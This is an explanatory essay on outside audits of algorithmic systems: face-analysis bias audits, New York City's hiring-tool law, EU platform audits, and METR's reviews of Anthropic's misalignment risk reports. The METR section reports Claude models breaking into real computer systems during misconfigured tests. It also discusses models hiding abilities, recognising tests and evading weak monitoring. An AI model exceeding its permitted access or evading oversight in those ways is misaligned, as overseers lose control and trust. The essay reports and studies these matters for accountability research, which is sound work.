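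Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Darker-skinned women misclassified, first audit | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | no | not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | no | not tested | 31.4% |

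Microsoft's error rate for this group fell by 93%, Face++'s by 88% and IBM's by about half. The two companies that the first audit had not covered had error rates at least five times those of Microsoft and Face++.

The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is limited because nobody had tested them in the first round. They may have been improving too, from a worse start. A company could also have tuned its software to posed portraits of politicians without improving it much on other pictures. But the researchers took the same measurements on the same photographs before and after, and they needed no inside access.

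Accuracy was also only part of the dispute, since some critics thought the police should not have facial recognition at all, however accurate it was. In June 2020, during protests over police violence, IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition, and Amazon suspended police use of its product for a year.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first attempt to require independent bias tests of commercial machine-learning software, according to *Code & conduct* (2024), a discussion paper from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. Since July 2023, the law has barred employers in the city from using an automated tool to screen applicants, or staff seeking promotion, unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the results on their websites and tell candidates about the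 tool at least ten working days before using it.

The employer chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor must not have helped to build, sell or use the tool, and must not have a significant financial interest in the employer or the supplier.

The test itself is simple. For each sex and each racial or ethnic group, and for combinations of the two, the auditor calculates

impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most-selected group

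If a tool sends 300 of 1,000 men and 210 of 1,000 women to interview, the ratio for women is 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.70. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool scores 0.70 can keep using it after publishing the figure.

The ratio also does not cover age or disability. It does not measure whether the tool picks good employees, so one that chose people at random would score close to 1.

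An auditor can also combine data from several employers that use the same tool, which can hide a problem at one of them. Suppose ten employers each have 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants. At nine of them, the tool selects 30% of each group. At the tenth, it selects 30% of the men but only 15% of the women, a ratio of 0.50. Across all ten, it selects 30% of the men and 28.5% of the women, so the ratio in the audit is 0.95.

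### Who decides whether the law applies

Local Law 144 covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's narrow definition, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other factors, including a person's opinion. An employer that gave the tool's score and an interview equal weight would fall outside the law. *Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024), the research paper behind the Ada Lovelace Institute's report, attributes the narrow definition to industry lobbying.

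Each employer decides for itself whether the rule covers it, and does not have to record its reasons or tell the city. Under a similar rule, the fictional bank could argue that its loan assistant needed no audit because a loan officer signs every refusal.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. Only 18 employers (4.6%) had posted an audit, and 13 (3.3%) had posted a notice telling applicants about a tool.

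The other 373 employers may have broken the law, used no such tool, or decided that the law did not cover theirs. An outsider cannot tell which from a missing audit, a condition the researchers called "null compliance". This makes the law very hard to enforce from public information.

Nearly all the audits that employers posted showed ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with bad results also have a strong reason to decide that the law does not apply to them, because a published ratio of 0.60 could help a rejected applicant sue under ordinary discrimination law. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and 40 of the tools score below 0.8. If half of the employers with good results publish them, but only one in twenty of those with bad results do, the public will see 30 good reports and 2 bad ones.

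The Ada Lovelace Institute and the research group Data & Society interviewed 17 auditors and other experts in late 2023. By their count, only about 20 employers in the city had completed and published an audit. Auditors had trouble getting the data they needed, and the law set no clear standards for their role. The Ada Lovelace Institute concluded that the law had "resoundingly failed" to create a robust auditing system that made hiring fairer. It blamed the narrow definition, weak enforcement and the decision to make employers publish audits rather than fix the problems they found.

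The law also had two benefits, according to the interviews. It gave auditors a standard test, and auditors reported that it had led some companies to adopt wider safeguards they might not otherwise have adopted. Their report is the best evidence that the law changed anything inside companies, but auditors earn their living from audits, and nobody measured whether applicants fared better.

### An audit of the enforcers

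In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the department that enforces New York City's AI hiring law. The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that the auditors called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and how accurately it checked employers.

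The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors looked at the same number and found 17 potential cases that the department had missed, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers. Officials had particular difficulty when an employer neither disclosed its use of AI nor posted an audit. The 2024 study found neither a disclosure nor an audit for most of the employers it examined.

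The department relied heavily on complaints, though applicants often do not know that software screened them. The Comptroller's report recorded only two complaints about hiring tools in two years. When the auditors called the city's helpline with test complaints, three quarters of the calls never reached the department.

The penalties are large enough to matter only if someone imposes them. The maximum is $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation. A full year could cost an employer $500 + 364 × $1,500 = $546,500. But if the employer thinks its chance of being caught is 1%, the expected cost is less than $5,500.

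The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the city promised improvements (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). The city has also passed Local Law 25 of 2026, which requires a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees (New York City Council, *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report*, 2026). The study could supply the missing evidence on outcomes, but it does not close the gap in the definition.

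### Europe's audits of large platforms

Companies have much less discretion over whether the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies to them. Its audit rules cover online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the European Commission publishes a list of them. The audits examine much besides AI, such as how a platform handles complaints about illegal posts, but they also cover the risks created by recommendation algorithms, the AI systems that choose what hundreds of millions of people see.

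Each platform must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. It chooses the auditor, but the firm must not sell it other services connected with the subject of the audit in the 12 months before the audit or the 12 months after it. The fee cannot depend on the result. The platform must give the auditors access to relevant data and premises and answer their questions. In the first round, EY audited Facebook and Instagram, KPMG audited TikTok, FTI Consulting audited X, and Holistic AI, a much smaller specialist firm, audited Wikipedia.

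Auditors reach a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on each legal duty, and one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. A platform could therefore fail because of gaps in its archive of advertisements or because it does little to protect children, so the overall opinion is a poor measure of how serious the problems are, and the conclusions on individual duties are more useful.

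If the opinion is not fully positive, the auditors must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The platform then has one month to adopt a report explaining how it will carry them out. It can reject a recommendation, but it must give reasons and describe what it will do instead. It must publish the audit and its report within three months of receiving the audit. Readers can therefore see what the auditors recommended and what the platform agreed to do, which New York's law does not ensure.

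The first audit reports appeared in late November 2024. Although the platforms paid for the audits, auditors reached negative conclusions about several platforms' compliance with some duties.

Those findings are hard to compare because some duties are vague. Two competent auditors should usually agree on whether a platform has met a specific duty, such as keeping a public archive of advertisements. But a platform must also take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it creates, and the auditor has to decide what that means for, say, an algorithm that keeps teenagers watching at night. A lenient auditor can reach a positive conclusion on such a duty without misstating any facts.

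### Changes after audits and after investigations

The best-documented changes under the DSA have followed questions or investigations by the Commission. In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite, an app that gave users points for watching videos, in France and Spain. The Commission opened proceedings on 22 April because TikTok had not assessed the risks before the launch, including addiction among children. TikTok suspended the rewards within days. It promised to withdraw the rewards programme from the EU and not to get round this commitment by launching a replacement, and the Commission made the promise binding on 5 August.

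A yearly audit could not have worked that quickly. The first audit reports appeared more than three months after TikTok's promise became binding, when the programme had already ended.

LinkedIn changed its advertising system without the European Commission opening a formal investigation. Campaign groups had complained that advertisers could use people's membership of LinkedIn groups to target them by sensitive traits such as political opinion. The Commission asked LinkedIn for information in March 2024, and in June the company removed that option in the EU.

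Other cases took longer. The Commission told X in July 2024 that it appeared to be breaking the rules on misleading design, advertising archives and researchers' access to data, and fined it €120 million in December 2025. On the same day, the Commission accepted binding commitments from TikTok to improve its advertising archive.

Changes that follow an audit are harder to trace. The company writes its own account of them, and the next yearly audit may be the first independent check on that account. Even if that audit finds that the fault has been fixed, the company might have already planned the fix or made it because the Commission was asking about the same subject.

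The comparison is somewhat unfair to audits. Investigators pick cases where they suspect a serious fault, so they are more likely to produce a dramatic change, while auditors must check every duty, including those the platform meets. Audits can also help investigators, because the Commission receives the reports and can use a negative conclusion as a lead. But a platform has far more reason to act on a letter from the Commission than on an audit report, because the Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. The dirtiest factories in Gujarat cut their pollution for much the same reason.

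### What METR concluded about Anthropic

Illinois will require yearly audits of frontier developers from 2028, but no law requires them yet. Anthropic voluntarily agreed to METR's reviews of its risk reports, which may be the longest public series of outside reviews.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section on misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Most of the section concerns two models, Mythos 5 and Model 2. Anthropic bases its argument on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can hide, that they are very unlikely to be severely misaligned in a way nobody has noticed, and that monitoring would probably prevent a catastrophe if some misalignment did exist. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong, including that models might recognise tests more often than it believes.

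Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined this argument for METR. They had only the internal version of the report, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but did neither. After Anthropic commented, METR changed some details but none of its conclusions.

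Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. That reassurance could stop holding within months if abilities keep growing at the rate METR measures.

METR was much more critical of the evidence. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A simple calculation shows why that matters. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the risk is really high. If a method reports "low" 90% of the time when the risk is low and 10% of the time when it is high, a report of "low" cuts the chance of high risk to

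0.2 × 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 3%

If the method also reports "low" 70% of the time when the risk is high, the chance falls only to about 16%. The figures are invented, but they show that a reassuring result is weak evidence of safety if the method would probably have given the same result in a dangerous case.

The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

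### More access, more redactions

METR published two more documents on 5 November, this time after seeing extensive private data. They concern how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for this kind of risk.

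The public can check very little of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. In response, METR provided a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

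The October reviewers could publish everything they saw, while the November reviewers saw much more but had to keep most of the best evidence private. Greater access can make an auditor's conclusion more reliable and still leave the public with less evidence to judge it by. The table of missing evidence is a good partial remedy because it shows readers how much they are taking on trust.

### Did Anthropic change anything?

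The reviews have clearly changed documents. Anthropic revised its pilot report on sabotage by its models during METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR (2026) later reviewed the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was very low, but considered several of the supporting claims weak. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the company's models posed little catastrophic risk through automated research. METR expected Anthropic to update the public version.

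A better report is useful, but it does not make a model safer. In one good example, METR's involvement led to the discovery of an actual fault. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the tests. Anthropic found the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts.

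That scan missed some transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff came across them in August while preparing material for METR, and found in them a fourth incident, from January. The company then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that software picked out and found no further cases of similar or worse severity.

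Anthropic's own staff found the fourth incident before METR had examined the transcripts, but they found it while assembling those transcripts for outside review. Similarly, a company's staff often discover a missing invoice while preparing for a financial auditor's visit. A count of the auditor's findings would not include this benefit.

The summer's misalignment incidents led to the biggest change that year. Both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training afterward to improve safety, according to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). As with TikTok, a visible failure seems to have changed the companies' behavior faster than a scheduled review.

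The commentator Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic could take away any authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it were held to the standards that accountants have to meet.

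The objection about authority is correct, because METR can't order Anthropic to do anything. METR's ties to Anthropic are a good reason to want other auditors as well, but its record suggests that they haven't made it lenient. It has repeatedly said in public that Anthropic's evidence was weak, including in a review that Anthropic could have vetoed.

A more basic difficulty, according to Cotra, is that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Talk of "auditing" such risks may therefore be premature. METR has to judge whether an argument is convincing, without a measurable limit like the 10% ceiling on wrong loan decisions that the bank's auditors can check.

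### The charge of audit-washing

Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu argue in the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* that a poor audit can be worse than none, because it gives false assurance and draws attention away from the harm it was meant to reduce. They cite Chris Hoofnagle's research on the outside privacy assessments that the US Federal Trade Commission requires in some settlements. Google submitted one suggesting perfect compliance for a period when several courts had ruled against the company, including in cases suggesting that it had broken wiretapping laws.

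A company can also get credit for an audit that it fails. Facebook, now Meta, commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018. In their final report in 2020, the auditors called some of the company's decisions to leave up posts by President Trump "significant setbacks for civil rights". Facebook hired a senior official for civil rights, but its chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, said it would not make every change the auditors wanted. Rashad Robinson, who led the campaign group Color of Change, compared the recommendations to "a road map without a vehicle". Goodman and Trehu accept that the auditors were independent and critical, but object that the audit had no agreed standard and that nothing forced the company to act.

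Supporters reply that early audits are bound to be flawed and that people learn to audit by auditing. Auditors need test methods, and regulators need past reports for comparison. Goodman and Trehu do not reject this argument, but they want clear answers about who audits, what they examine, why, and by what standard, so that AI audits can become as useful as financial ones.

The evidence from New York mostly supports the critics, though for a slightly different reason than the one they give. Too few employers published audits for the reports to have falsely reassured many people. The law itself is more misleading, because someone who hears that the city requires bias audits may assume that an employer's tool has had one. The standard test helps auditors, but it protects few applicants as long as employers can decide that they do not need it.

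There is a stronger case that the European audits are building a useful record, because their auditors have reported failures and platforms have to answer in public. A company would struggle to use a negative opinion as advertising. False assurance is more likely when an auditor gives a positive conclusion on a vague duty. Readers may take it as proof that an algorithm is safe for children when the auditor checked only that the platform had a plausible plan. The record will be much more useful if later auditors check whether earlier fixes worked, as Raji and Buolamwini did for face analysis.

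METR's reviews support the reply most strongly, because they include the evaluators' doubts and, in November, describe what the evaluators could not publish. They are also the easiest to misuse. "Independent evaluators agree that the risk is low" accurately describes the October review, but leaves out that METR relied mainly on the models' limits and considered the company's evidence far from adequate.
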